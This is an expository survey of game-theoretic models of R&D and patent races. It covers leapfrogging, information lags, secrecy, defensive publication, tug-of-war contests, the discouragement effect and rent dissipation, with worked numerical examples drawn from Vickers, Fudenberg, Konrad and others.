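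If the new technology is better than the old one, the incumbent also gains something by winning. Vickers calls this a hybrid race. Close to the finish, the incumbent carries on and wins the patent. Farther away, it stops but still deters its rival. In Osborne's race, suppose owning the new technology is worth an extra 3.5 to the incumbent, and the challenger is five steps from the finish. The incumbent would finish if it were three steps away, at a cost of 3, but would stop if it were four steps away. In the second case, nobody would develop the technology, although the challenger would have done so at a profit if it had no rival.

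An established firm may have the other advantages as well. Vickers gives the example of a firm that already has a sales network, which a newcomer would have to build before selling the new product, so the established firm gets more from the same patent. It may also have more research experience and cheaper finance. Each of these advantages moves the boundary in its favor.

The result for the asymmetrical race depends on leaving out discounting. With discounting, a challenger's victory far in the future is a smaller loss to the incumbent today, so the incumbent is less willing to pay to prevent it. Vickers could not fully solve that version. Since the incumbent's advantage is greatest far from the finish line, discounting could weaken the result where it is most striking.

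### How much depends on certainty

At most one player invests at any position in these races, but real competitors often work on the same problem for years, as Celera and the Human Genome Project did. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, objected that a model in which all firms but one drop out at the start cannot show how effort changes during a race.

Vickers made a similar admission. The thesis calls the lack of uncertainty the least satisfactory aspect of the models, and it attributes the "stark nature of the results" partly to the players' complete information about each other and the race. A follower that knows it will lose has no reason to take a single step. Osborne suggests that both players might run if neither knew the other's costs, because each could then think it had a chance, at least until it had seen enough of its rival's behavior.

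Vickers considered several ways of relaxing the assumptions and found none that led to a full solution:

- If the players move simultaneously, there is no equilibrium in which each follows a definite plan. They would have to choose their moves partly at random, and Harris and Vickers could not find such an equilibrium for their general model.
- If the players know the gap between them but not the distance to the line, an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, but Harris and Vickers could not describe it.
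- If a player does not know how much its rival values the prize, there may be many equilibria. Ariel Rubinstein had found this in a much simpler bargaining game.

Vickers therefore turned to simpler models with random progress, in which a follower may stay in the race because the leader might get stuck. Liu found that the chance of a lucky jump can have a similar effect. The critical distances are still a useful benchmark for these models because they show how large a lead has to be when a follower can't hope for luck or a mistake by its rival.

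## Leapfrogging: how a follower can stay in the race

The follower in the head-start model stayed out because it could not leapfrog, that is, pass the leader in accumulated progress before the race ended. Fudenberg and colleagues built two other models in which the follower can leapfrog. In one, research proceeds in stages, and in the other, firms see each other's work after a delay. Later authors added secrecy, risky methods and publications that spoil the leader's patent.

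### Research in two stages

In the two-stage model, a firm must find a workable concept before it can start turning the concept into a patentable design. Each stage takes a random amount of time. When a firm finds the concept, its rival immediately learns that it has done so.

Suppose the patent is worth 9, research costs 4 a year, a firm's hazard rate is 1 a year in both stages, and there is no discounting. A firm without a rival expects to spend a year on each stage, so its expected profit is 9 − 4 − 4 = 1. Once it has the concept, its expected profit from then on is 9 − 4 = 5. If both firms have the concept, each has an even chance of winning the patent and expects to pay for another half a year of research, so each expects 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

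Suppose one firm has the concept and the other is still looking for it. On average, half a year passes before either the leader wins the patent or the follower finds the concept, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the follower stayed, it would spend an average of 2 for an even chance at a position worth 2.5. The follower quits because staying has an expected loss of 0.75.

If neither firm ever quit, each would expect to lose 0.5 over the whole race, which makes the race a natural monopoly. Both firms still enter, because each has an even chance of finding the concept first, after which its rival quits and leaves it a race worth 5. Each expects to pay 2 during the search, so its expected profit is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If the concept always took exactly one year of work, this would be the earlier head-start example with a prize of 9, and a firm that started a day late would stay out.

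With a constant hazard rate, neither firm is ahead until one of them finds the concept. In Fudenberg and colleagues' Proposition 2, one firm starts before the other, and the hazard rate rises with experience during the search for the concept but is constant during the design stage.

The outcome depends on a critical amount of experience. If a firm's rival finds the concept, the firm quits if it has less experience than this and stays if it has more, because it is then close enough to finding the concept itself. The race has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The leader always stays unless the follower finds the concept before the leader has the critical experience. Depending on the costs and hazard rates, the follower does one of the following:

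- It stays out from the start, which is epsilon-preemption.
- It searches until the leader reaches the critical experience, and quits then if neither firm has found the concept.
- It keeps working until somebody wins the patent, unless the leader finds the concept before the follower has the critical experience.

The last outcome occurs if a firm's hazard rate in the search doubles to 2 after its first year and the rest of the example stays the same. The critical experience is then about 9.8 months. At that point, the losses a firm expects before its hazard rate doubles equal the gains it expects afterwards. The race is still a natural monopoly, since two firms that started together and never quit would each expect to lose about 0.23. But a follower that starts a month late competes. If it finds the concept before the leader has 9.8 months of experience, it leapfrogs the leader and the leader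 quits.

In this example, finding the concept later is worth less to the follower. While the leader has less than 9.8 months of experience, the discovery drives the leader out and is worth 5. Just after 9.8 months, the leader would stay, and the discovery is worth only 3.46. Its value falls to 3.33 by the end of the leader's first year because the leader becomes increasingly likely to catch up. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this to a patent that will lose its value when a substitute reaches the market. A follower may pursue such a prize for a while and then give up.

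The firms also compete if the hazard rate is constant in the search stage and rises in the design stage. Both search for the concept, and when one finds it, the other either quits at once or keeps searching until a fixed date.

### Seeing the rival's work late

In Fudenberg and colleagues' third model, the research itself involves no luck. In each period, a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step or take two. Taking two steps costs more than twice as much as taking one. A firm knows what its rival did in earlier periods but not what it is doing in the current one, so the length of a period is the information lag. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins the patent. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone farther wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance.

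Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 4 and a double step costs 12. If the firms are level and one step from the end, both take a double step, because a firm that took a single step would lose. Each expects 50 − 12 = 38. Firms that are level with up to eight steps left also take double steps, because a firm that took a single step would fall behind, and being behind is worth nothing. They stay level to the end, and chance decides who gets the patent.

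Suppose the leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. If the leader were sure to take a single step, the follower would take two and have an even chance of winning the patent. If the leader were sure to take two steps, the follower could not catch up and would quit, but then the leader would save money by taking only one. Each firm therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

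Let p be the probability that the leader takes a single step. The follower is indifferent between quitting and taking a double step if

50p − 12 = 0,

so p is 0.24, and the leader sprints with probability 0.76. Let q be the probability that the follower quits. A double step gives the leader a certain profit of 100 − 12 = 88, so the leader is indifferent if

100q + 50(1 − q) − 4 = 88,

which makes q equal to 0.84. The follower draws level only if it sprints and the leader does not, which happens about 4% of the time. It then has an even chance of winning.

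A follower two steps behind quits. Even if it took a double step, it would still be at least one step behind, since the leader always moves. The follower's expected profit from one step behind is zero, so it would pay for the double step and gain nothing.

The same method gives the probabilities for a one-step lead farther from the end:

| Steps the leader has left | Value to the follower of drawing level, before the cost of 12 | Chance that the leader sprints | Chance that the follower sprints |
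|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 76% | 16% |
| 2 | 38 | 68% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 38 | 68% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 26 | 54% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 26 | 54% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 14 | 14% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 14 | 14% | 6.9% |
| 8 or more | 2 or less | 0% | 0% |

Drawing level is worth less when the end is far away, because the firms would then have to sprint the rest of the way. With eight or more steps left, a one-step lead makes the follower quit immediately. If the firms are level with nine steps left, each sprints with probability 0.85, takes one step with probability 0.09 and stands still with probability 0.06. Each firm's expected profit is zero because the competition uses up the value of the patent.

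A larger prize lengthens the part of the race in which a follower may compete. If the patent is worth 200, a follower one step behind may sprint when the leader has as many as 15 steps left, instead of 7. But Fudenberg and colleagues' equations imply that a larger prize makes the follower work less hard at a given position, although they write that it makes both firms work harder and leapfrogging more likely. When the leader is one step from the end, doubling the prize raises the leader's chance of sprinting from 0.76 to 0.88 and lowers the follower's from 0.16 to 0.08. The leader has more to lose, so a smaller risk of a challenge is enough to make it sprint.

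Halving the length of a period shortens the lag, and a firm can then take half a step at a cost of 2 or a whole step at a cost of 6. The game is the same as before except that the moves are half as long. Now a follower half a step behind may compete, but a follower one step behind quits. Halving the lag again halves the lead that deters the follower, and as the lag shrinks to zero, epsilon-preemption returns.

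At the ordinary pace of one step per period, a follower competes only if it is no more than one information lag behind, which is the time firms take to learn of each other's work. If the lag is six months, a follower six months behind may still try to catch up, but one a year behind quits. If the lag is three months, a follower six months behind also quits. Lags also matter when competitors agree to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an AI developer that secretly breaks such an agreement can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out.

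In this model, the follower's expected profit is zero no matter how long the lag is. Fudenberg and colleagues did not think this would hold in general. If discovery is uncertain enough and the lag is long enough, several firms can expect a profit. With an infinite lag, firms never learn about their rivals, so they can only follow the fixed plans in Lee and Wilde's model.

### Secret progress and slow results

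In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani consider firms that hide their progress until they apply for a patent. Each firm's invention gains value in random jumps, and the race ends when one firm files. A firm files once its invention's value reaches a threshold, which falls over time because the firm grows more worried that its rival is about to file.

If the firms could see each other's progress, the fear of losing the patent would make one firm willing to file early, which would make the other willing to file earlier still. Both would then start with the low requirement for filing that secretive firms approach only after a long time. Secrecy therefore makes the race last longer on average and gives a follower more time for a lucky jump. Both firms have the same requirement at any date, so the firm that files is always ahead at that moment, and a follower must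 leapfrog its rival to win.

Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that stronger patent rights can delay filing. Stronger rights make the current invention more valuable, but they also increase the reward for improving it before filing. That reward matters more when research is expensive compared with developing the finished invention.

*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies a race in which results are delayed. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides once how much to invest in a discovery that may be impossible. They see what earlier investors spent, but nobody learns whether an attempt succeeded until a fixed time later. A newcomer can therefore lose to an attempt that is already under way.

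In one numerical example, results take one year, and investors invest only if there is at least a 29% chance that the discovery is possible and no earlier attempt will succeed. If they initially think there is a 40% chance that the discovery is possible, they invest fully for about 0.48 years, then stop because too many attempts are under way. If the first results are failures, investment resumes after one year at 40% of its original level and gradually falls to 32% before the next break. The new investors are less optimistic about the discovery than those who stayed out during the break, but fewer unfinished attempts could succeed before theirs.

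Investors who are 90% confident at the start take no breaks. They invest fully for about 3.7 years and then gradually invest less. The breaks also disappear if the cost of investing rises faster than the amount invested, although investment can still go up and down.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the choice with the search for planets outside the solar system. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, years of failure had lowered hopes of finding one but also discouraged many competitors. Queloz and Michel Mayor announced their discovery in 1995.

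In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a delay in seeing a rival's effort can encourage a follower that is close behind, because the follower can use the delay to catch up before the leader can respond. In the model by Klein and colleagues, a delay in learning results can keep newcomers out. A newcomer already knows how much others have invested, and the delay means only that one of them may be about to win.

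### Gambling to catch up

In Liu's model, only the firm in front can make the discovery. The follower uses a risky method until the gap reaches a calculable maximum, and then quits.

Suppose the risky method is as fast on average as the safe one, and there is no discounting. Liu's equations then imply that the follower quits when the gap reaches

k* = (σ / √(2λ)) × arccosh((φ + √(φ² + 8)) / 4).

λ is the leader's hazard rate, φ is λ times the prize, divided by the running cost, and arccosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. The spread σ is the standard deviation of a year's progress with the risky method, where one unit of progress is what the safe method achieves in a year.

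Suppose the prize is worth 10, research costs 4 a year and λ is 1 a year. The follower then quits when the gap reaches 0.72σ, which is nearly nine months if σ is 1 and 26 days if σ is 0.1. If σ is 1, doubling the prize raises the limit to about 14 months.

Faster discovery can raise or lower the follower's limit. When σ is 1, increasing λ from 1 to 3 raises the limit from 0.72 years to 0.83, because being in front becomes more valuable. Increasing λ to 10 brings the limit back down to 0.72, because the leader will probably win before the follower can catch up.

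A prize for the loser can keep a follower in the race even if it has no hope of catching up. Suppose the leader's hazard rate is 1 a year, the follower's is 0.2, and research costs each of them 4 a year. If the winner receives the whole prize of 10, a follower that is far behind earns only 2 a year on average and quits. If a sponsor divides the 10 almost equally, each firm receives about 5 when either succeeds, which is worth about 6 a year on average, so neither quits. Liu found that such a division also minimizes the expected time to a discovery, because both firms keep working. If the budget is small enough, though, giving everything to the winner is best.

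*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) argues that competitors can improve on the best existing solution in small steps if they can see it, but must try to leap past it if it is secret. Such leaps are rarer than small improvements, so followers may find it harder to catch up with an AI developer that does not release its best models.

### Publishing to block the leader's patent

A follower can also slow the leader down by publishing its own research. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious, given what the public already knows. Parchomovsky's *Publish or Perish* (2000) describes a firm that has designed a computer chip 10% faster than any existing one. If a rival publishes its own design first, the faster chip may no longer differ enough from public knowledge to qualify for a patent.

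In *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, Bar (2006) found that firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Publishing sets both firms back and gives the follower a chance to catch up. Suppose a patent requires three steps beyond what is public, and the leader has taken two and the follower one. If neither firm publishes or quits, and each is equally likely to take the next step, the follower has a 25% chance of winning.

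If the follower publishes its step, the patent requires one more step from both firms. The leader now has two left and the follower has three. The gap is still one step, but the follower has more time to close it, and its chance of winning rises to 31%. If the patent had originally required six steps, publishing would raise the follower's chance only from 36% to 38%. Publishing therefore helps the follower most when the leader is about to finish.

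Bar also found that firms publish more readily if they are patient or more likely to succeed at research. If they can also choose how much to spend on research, they use publication as a substitute for that spending. A follower may therefore publish to delay the leader instead of spending more to catch up.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubted that followers could often block a leader's patent by publishing under the US law of the time. The law favored the first person to conceive an invention, even if somebody else applied for the patent first, and this protected leaders from most later publications. A follower could still block a patent if the leader waited more than a year after the publication to apply. But opportunities to block a patent tended to come when the follower still had a real chance of winning, so publishing might have blocked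 the follower's own patent.

They also noted that a follower could instead show the leader an article ready for publication and offer to withhold it in return for a cheap license. The leader would keep its patent, and both firms could be better off than if the article appeared.

The America Invents Act of 2011 changed US patent law to favor the first inventor to file. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) found that, around the time of the reform, firms filed fewer patents in technologies where they lagged behind their peers, or abandoned the field. They also published more scientific papers in those technologies, which the study interprets as an attempt to block competitors' patents. The results are evidence that followers both give up and try to obstruct the leader.

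Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, including with most of the industrial firms in Germany's DAX 30 share index. Of the companies they interviewed, 70% published inventions to prevent others from patenting them, and some published as many as a third of their inventions for this reason. The 70% includes any firm that wants to keep an invention free for its own use, so it does not show how often followers publish to catch up.

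Lichtman and colleagues point out that a leader can also publish to persuade followers to quit, either by showing how far ahead it is or by making the eventual patent less valuable. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2008) analyzes one case where research is so expensive that disclosing good results always deters the rival.

### Does leapfrogging only postpone monopoly?

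In the simplest two-stage example, two firms compete until one finds the concept, and then one of them quits. Leapfrogging may therefore seem only to delay preemption by one stage. Fudenberg and colleagues credit Roger Guesnerie and Patrick Rey with a stronger version of this objection. If the first firm to complete the first stage always becomes a monopolist, completing that stage is like winning a patent worth the profit from the rest of the race. The first stage is then a race of its own, and epsilon-preemption may occur at its start.

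Whether a firm that starts slightly late can compete depends on the cost of the first stage. In the two-stage example with constant hazard rates, finding the concept first is worth 5. Suppose each firm must also set up a laboratory before it can search, at a cost of 4 a year. If setup takes one month, two firms that start together each expect a profit of 0.17, and a firm that starts slightly late still competes. If it takes two months, each expects to lose 0.17. The first stage is then a natural monopoly too, and a firm that starts a day late stays out.

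The objection is therefore correct for some races. But when both firms enter, the delay matters because two firms search for the concept instead of one. The expected search then takes half a year instead of a year, and the firm that starts late may become the monopolist.

A firm may also stay in the race after its rival completes a stage. In Proposition 2, it stays if it already has enough experience. It may also stay if it can reduce its effort rather than choose only between full effort and none, as Doraszelski found for a race without stages. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) uses a two-stage race in which firms choose their hazard rates and the cost rises with the square of the rate.

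Suppose the patent is worth 10, a hazard rate of e costs 5e² a year, the firms see each other's progress, and there is almost no discounting. Each firm starts with a hazard rate of about 0.36 a year. When one completes the first stage, it raises its rate to 0.38 and the follower cuts its rate to 0.25. The follower has a 40% chance of catching up before the leader wins. If it does, both firms raise their rates to 0.67.

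Secrecy further weakens the effect of a completed stage, because the follower does not know that it is behind. In Kocourek's model, a firm that has not completed the first stage becomes more convinced that its rival has, and gradually reduces its effort. But it never becomes certain, since a rival that had completed the stage long ago would probably have won by now. If the rival's hazard rate is 1 a year in the first stage and 2 in the second, the probability that it has completed the first stage is 39% after a year without a patent and never exceeds 50%.

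News of the leader's progress may even encourage the follower. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which firms do not know how hard the first stage is. If one firm succeeds, the other has reason to think the stage is easier than it feared. Suppose the stage is equally likely to be impossible or to have a hazard rate of 1 a year. After two firms have each worked for a year without success, the chance that it is possible is only 12%, but if one then succeeds, the other knows that it is possible.

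A leader that wants its rival to quit may therefore have to reveal its progress, which it will not always want to do. Kocourek found that when a firm reveals a breakthrough, a rival without one is discouraged, but a rival that has already had one works harder. Firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only when research is so difficult that the rival is unlikely to catch up soon, and they never reveal one when research is easy.

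In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), firms choose between developing a product with existing technology and first looking for a faster way to develop it. If a firm sees that its rival has found the faster technology, it puts more of its resources into developing the product with the existing one. It may still win despite its slower technology. Kim and Poggi also found that a very large prize can lead firms to hide such discoveries, so their rivals don't know they have fallen behind.

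## The tug-of-war and the discouragement of the follower

Vickers ended the thesis chapter on races with two models in which a follower can cut its effort instead of quitting. In both models, luck affects every step, and the players can change their effort whenever their positions change. Harris and Vickers later published two models of the same kind in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987).

### Winning by a margin

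In a tug-of-war, the winner is the first player to get a fixed number of steps ahead of the other. A game of tennis that reaches deuce is a tug-of-war with a margin of two. Vickers admitted that few economic competitions work like this. The model is attractive because only the gap between the players matters, so a single number describes the state of the contest and the model has an exact solution.

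Two players compete for a prize worth V, which goes to the first to lead by N steps. A player that makes effort x completes its next step at hazard rate x and pays ½x² per unit of time. Neither player discounts the future.

Let Q(n) be the profit that a player expects from now on when it is n steps ahead, where a negative n means that it is behind. Its effort is x(n), and its rival's effort is x(−n). The next step takes the player to a lead of n + 1 or n − 1, so

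Q(n) = [x(n)Q(n+1) + x(−n)Q(n−1) − ½x(n)²] / [x(n) + x(−n)].

This is Lee and Wilde's formula without discounting, except that the prize for each step is a better position. The player chooses the x(n) that makes Q(n) as large as possible, which gives

x(n) = Q(n+1) − Q(n).

A player's effort therefore equals the amount it would gain by completing a step. Putting this back into the formula for Q(n) gives

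½x(n)² = x(−n) × x(n−1).

If 1 − n replaces n, the right-hand side does not change, so x(n) = x(1−n). Put another way, x(−n) = x(n+1), which means that a player n steps behind works exactly as hard as a player n + 1 steps ahead. The equation then becomes

½x(n)² = x(n+1) × x(n−1),

so each ratio x(n+1)/x(n) is half the ratio before it. The first, x(1)/x(0), is 1, and the next three are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying them together gives

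x(n) = x(0) × 2^(−n(n−1)/2).

Only x(0) remains. Each effort is the difference in value between two neighboring positions, so the efforts add up to the difference between losing and winning, which is V. For a large N, this means

2x(0) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) = V,

and x(0) is about 0.305V. The series converges so quickly that the margin hardly matters once it exceeds two or three steps. The exact figure is 0.381V when N is 2 and 0.318V when N is 3.

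### What each step of a lead is worth

The solution gives the following values when the winning margin is large:

| Lead in steps | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of taking the next step | Leader's chance of winning | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305V | 0.305V | 1/2 | 50% | 0.20V | 0.20V |
| 1 | 0.305V | 0.152V | 2/3 | 80% | 0.50V | 0.04V |
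| 2 | 0.152V | 0.038V | 4/5 | 96% | 0.80V | 0.005V |
| 3 | 0.038V | 0.005V | 8/9 | 99.5% | 0.96V | 0.0003V |

The first step has the largest effect. It raises the leader's expected profit from 0.20V to 0.50V and cuts the follower's from 0.20V to 0.04V. The follower then halves its effort, while the leader works as hard as before. If the lead grows to two steps, the leader also reduces its effort.

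In the discouragement effect, being behind reduces the follower's effort, which also lets the leader ease off. The follower gains little from a step forward because the leader would respond. If a player two steps behind closes the gap to one, the leader doubles its effort, and the follower is still behind.

Almost all of the leader's advantage comes from this difference in effort. If both players always worked equally hard, a player n steps ahead would win with probability (N + n)/(2N). With a winning margin of ten steps, a one-step lead would then give the leader a 55% chance of winning, compared with 80% in Vickers's equilibrium.

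Konrad (2012), in *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, identified the same pattern in races, elimination tournaments and repeated fights over a leading position. The pattern seems to depend on contests having several rounds. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, found that in single-round contests where one player is stronger, the inequality can raise or lower total effort, depending on the model. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports that discouragement appears in two-round laboratory contests but is weaker than the theory predicts.

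### A discouraged follower does not quit

In Vickers's model, as in Doraszelski's race, the follower never stops working, however far behind it is, because a very small effort costs almost nothing.

In practice, even a small cost of staying in the contest can turn discouragement into quitting. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and hazard rates are per year. A follower two steps behind expects a profit of only 0.05, and on average about half a year passes before either player completes another step. If staying in also cost 0.1 a year, or 1% of the prize, for an office or a license, the follower would expect to pay slightly more than its expected profit before that next step.

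The model probably exaggerates how far a leader eases off, because its players do not discount the future and the leader therefore loses nothing by winning late. A leader that wanted the prize soon would have a reason to keep working. As Vickers noted, a firm without a rival would have no best speed in this model, because it could always save money by going more slowly. With the same prize of 10, level players complete a step every two months on average, but the next step takes 2.3 years when the lead is three steps and almost 20 years when it is four.

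### The size of the steps

Vickers also considered what happens when the same winning margin consists of more and smaller steps. The next table compares players that are all halfway to victory:

| Steps in the winning margin | Lead in steps | Leader's chance of winning | Share of the prize that the players will still spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 96% | 19% |
| 8 | 4 | 99.97% | 0.5% |

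The same pattern holds for a smaller lead. A player one-eighth of the way to victory has an 80% chance of winning if the margin has eight steps and a 96% chance if it has 16. Smaller steps should also be cheaper, but that does not affect these figures, because it speeds up both players in the same proportion.

The follower needs only one or two lucky discoveries to draw level when the steps are large, but a long run of them when the steps are small, against a leader that is working much harder. As the steps shrink further, even a slight lead becomes decisive. This is close to epsilon-preemption, although the follower never quite stops working. It suggests that a given lead is safer in a field that advances through many small improvements than through a few breakthroughs.

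### The first to finish

Vickers's second model is a more natural description of a patent race: the winner is the first player to complete a given number of stages. Effort, cost and luck work as before. The state of the race now consists of two numbers, the stages each player has left, and Vickers had to calculate the efforts one position at a time. For up to three stages, they are as follows:

| Player's own stages left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
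|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67V | 0.38V | 0.17V |
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.36V | 0.31V |
| 3 | 0.07V | 0.19V | 0.30V |

Suppose the leader has one stage left and the follower has two. The leader's effort is 0.38V and the follower's is 0.25V, so the leader has a 60% chance of completing the next stage first and winning. If the follower completes a stage first, the players are level and each has an even chance of winning. Overall, the leader wins about 80% of the time.

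Part of that advantage is the head start itself, because the leader needs fewer stages. The rest comes from the follower's lower effort:

| Leader's stages left | Follower's stages left | Leader's chance of winning if both worked equally hard | Leader's chance of winning in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 69% | 78% |
| 1 | 3 | 88% | 94% |

Discouragement therefore adds five to nine percentage points in these positions, compared with 25 for a one-step lead in a tug-of-war with a margin of ten. A short race favors the leader even without discouragement.

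Level players work harder as they approach the end. Their effort is 0.30V with three stages left, 0.36V with two and 0.67V with one. But a leader can slow down near the finish, because its effort depends more on how close its rival is than on how close the prize is. If the follower has three stages left, the leader's effort is 0.31V when it has two stages left and only 0.17V when it has one.

Harris and Vickers showed that in their main model, the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows. Like the tug-of-war, this model depends on a single measure of position. In their second model, which tracks two positions, both results hold only under certain conditions. Vickers stopped the calculation at three stages and described the model as a tentative step.

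In Doraszelski's race, by contrast, the follower eventually works harder, because the leader can rely on its past work. In a race by stages, past work brings the finish closer but does not help to complete the next stage, so a leader that stops working makes no more progress.

### When the higher spender always wins the step

Luck gives Vickers's follower a reason to continue. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, removed luck by making each step an all-pay auction, in which both players pay their bids and the higher bidder always wins. Their players discount the future.

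Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each player, a player must get two steps ahead to win, and each extra round reduces the prize's value by 10%. The player that wins the first step needs only one more. Its rival then spends nothing and the leader wins the second step, because the rival could at best return to a level position, which is worth nothing to either player.

The first step therefore decides the contest. Winning it is worth 81, the prize discounted over two rounds. As in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's bidding model, each player bids at random, here between 0 and 81. Together they spend 81 on average, so neither expects a profit.

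The outcome is less extreme when one player starts slightly closer to victory. If player A needs a net gain of two steps and player B needs three, both bid, but A has more to gain. A wins the first step 76% of the time, and B then gives up. If B wins it, their positions are reversed. Overall, A has an 81% chance of winning the contest and an expected profit of 43.

Konrad and Kovenock proved that the players compete in at most two neighboring positions, which they call tipping states. In every other position, neither player spends anything and the favored player advances unopposed to victory. The follower quits in these positions instead of becoming discouraged, because a small bid cannot beat a rival that is willing to bid more.

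The follower's discouragement depends on the penalty for losing. Konrad and Kovenock assume that the loser receives nothing but suffers no penalty. In a similar model by Agastya and McAfee, the loser does suffer a penalty, and because the players discount the future, each would rather lose later than sooner. A player close to defeat may then fight to postpone it, and effort can rise as the lead grows.

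### A prize for every step

*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) applies the same bidding rule to a race that goes to the first player to win a fixed number of steps. If the players start level and value the prize equally, they spend the full value of the prize on the first step, and the loser gives up.

But a step can also bring a reward of its own. A firm that completes one stage of research may be able to use the result to reduce its costs elsewhere, even if it never wins the patent. Suppose the final prize is worth 100 to each player and every step brings a separate reward of 10. If neither player is about to win, the contest for the next step looks like this:

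| Gap between the players | Expected spending on the step, both players together | Leader's chance of taking the step |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 110 | 50% |
| One step | 5.5 | 95% |
| Two steps or more | 10 | 50% |

When the leader is two or more steps ahead, the next step cannot change who the favorite is, so the players compete only for the reward of 10. That reward is worth the same to both, so the follower is as likely to win it as the leader. When the leader is one step ahead, the follower could draw level, and the leader bids high enough to make that unlikely.

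The follower therefore stays active even when it is far behind. It is still unlikely to win, because at some point it has to catch up from one step behind. The example shows that a follower can keep working without seriously challenging the leader.

### When one player wants the prize slightly more

Players can differ in how much they value the prize as well as in their positions. In the bidding version of the tug-of-war, patience determines which difference matters more. Suppose the prize is worth 110 to A and 100 to B. If each round of delay reduces its value by 10%, B is the favorite as soon as it is one step closer to victory than A. If each round reduces its value by only 1%, B must be at least ten steps closer to be the favorite.

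Hammond (2022), in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, found that tiny differences can also be decisive when luck plays a part. In this game, two players compete to move a counter along an endless line of positions. On each turn both stake money, and a player's chance of moving the counter in its direction equals its share of the total stake. A player wins if the counter moves off in its direction forever.

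In equilibrium, the players stake large amounts around one position, which Hammond calls the battlefield. Both players' stakes fall quickly as the counter moves away from it, but the losing player's stakes fall much faster, so the leader still spends far more than its rival.

For given prizes there are infinitely many equilibria, and the battlefield can be at any position, depending on the equilibrium. Who counts as the leader therefore depends partly on what the players expect of each other.

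These equilibria exist only if the two players' prizes are almost identical. Hammond proved that the smaller prize must be at least a certain fraction of the larger, and that this fraction is at most 0.999904. Numerical evidence suggests that the fraction is at least 0.9999. On a long but finite line, changing the relative size of the prizes by about one part in 10,000 is enough to shift control of the contest from one player to the other.

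This resembles epsilon-preemption, but the decisive advantage is a slightly larger prize instead of a slight head start.

### When money has no other use

All these followers cut their effort because they can keep what they do not spend. *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War* (Klumpp, 2021) instead studies players whose fixed budgets have no value outside the contest. For example, two start-ups might compete for a series of local markets with investors' money. Their founders care only about beating the other firm, so they gain nothing by leaving money unspent.

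In equilibrium, both players invest the same percentage of their remaining budgets in each step. The ratio between their budgets never changes, and neither do their chances of winning a step. If the budgets are equal, every step is an even contest, whoever is ahead. With a winning margin of L, a player that leads by d steps wins with probability

(L + d) / (2L),

the same as if both players always worked equally hard. With a margin of six, a one-step lead gives the leader a 58% chance and a three-step lead a 75% chance. The corresponding figures in Vickers's model are 80% and 99.5%.

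The players spend a larger share of their remaining money as the lead grows. With equal budgets and a winning margin of six, each invests 2.8% of its remaining money when they are level and 9.1% when one is a single step from victory. They spread their money over the expected remaining length of the contest, which is shorter when one player is about to win.

A larger budget can matter more than a lead. Suppose one player has twice the other's budget, and a player's odds of winning each step are proportional to the square root of its spending. The richer player wins 59% of the steps. If the contest goes to the first player to get six steps ahead, the richer player wins 89% of the time from a level start and 66% of the time from three steps behind.

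Klumpp derived these strategies algebraically, then checked numerically whether either player could do better by deviating from them. The strategies passed when spending affected the odds no more strongly than in this example, but failed when the effect was stronger.

The comparison shows that discouragement depends on the follower having a better use for its money, such as another product or another race. A company that can do only one thing, or a team that loses any budget it doesn't spend, has much less reason to reduce its effort.

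### How much of the prize the players spend

Economists often compare total spending in a contest with the value of the prize. If the two are equal, the players as a group gain nothing. Discouragement should keep spending below the value of the prize, because the players stop competing hard once one of them is ahead.

In Vickers's tug-of-war, two players who start level each have an even chance of winning the prize V. When the margin needed to win is large, each expects a profit of about 0.20V and so spends about 0.30V on average. Together they spend 61% of the prize, compared with 33% when a single step decides the contest. Most of the increase comes from raising the margin from one step to two, which brings their combined spending to 52%.

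Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that this property is general. In their model, players spend money on a series of battles, and a player that spends more in a battle is more likely, but not certain, to win it. Under one common rule, which Hammond also used, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending in that battle.

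Their first theorem applies to any contest that can end after a finite number of battles. Under the common rule, an evenly matched battle leaves each player with a quarter of the value of winning it, after costs. They use this to show that at least (1/4)^N of the prize remains unspent, where N is the smallest number of battles that can settle the contest. In a tug-of-war with a margin of two, the players therefore spend less than 94% of the prize.

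That limit approaches 100% as the margin grows. A second theorem shows that, for any given rule of this kind, a single ceiling below 100% applies to every margin, so spending cannot approach the full prize even in a very long tug-of-war. Under the common rule, the equations imply that the players spend 50% of the prize when the margin is one, and about 63% when it is two or more.

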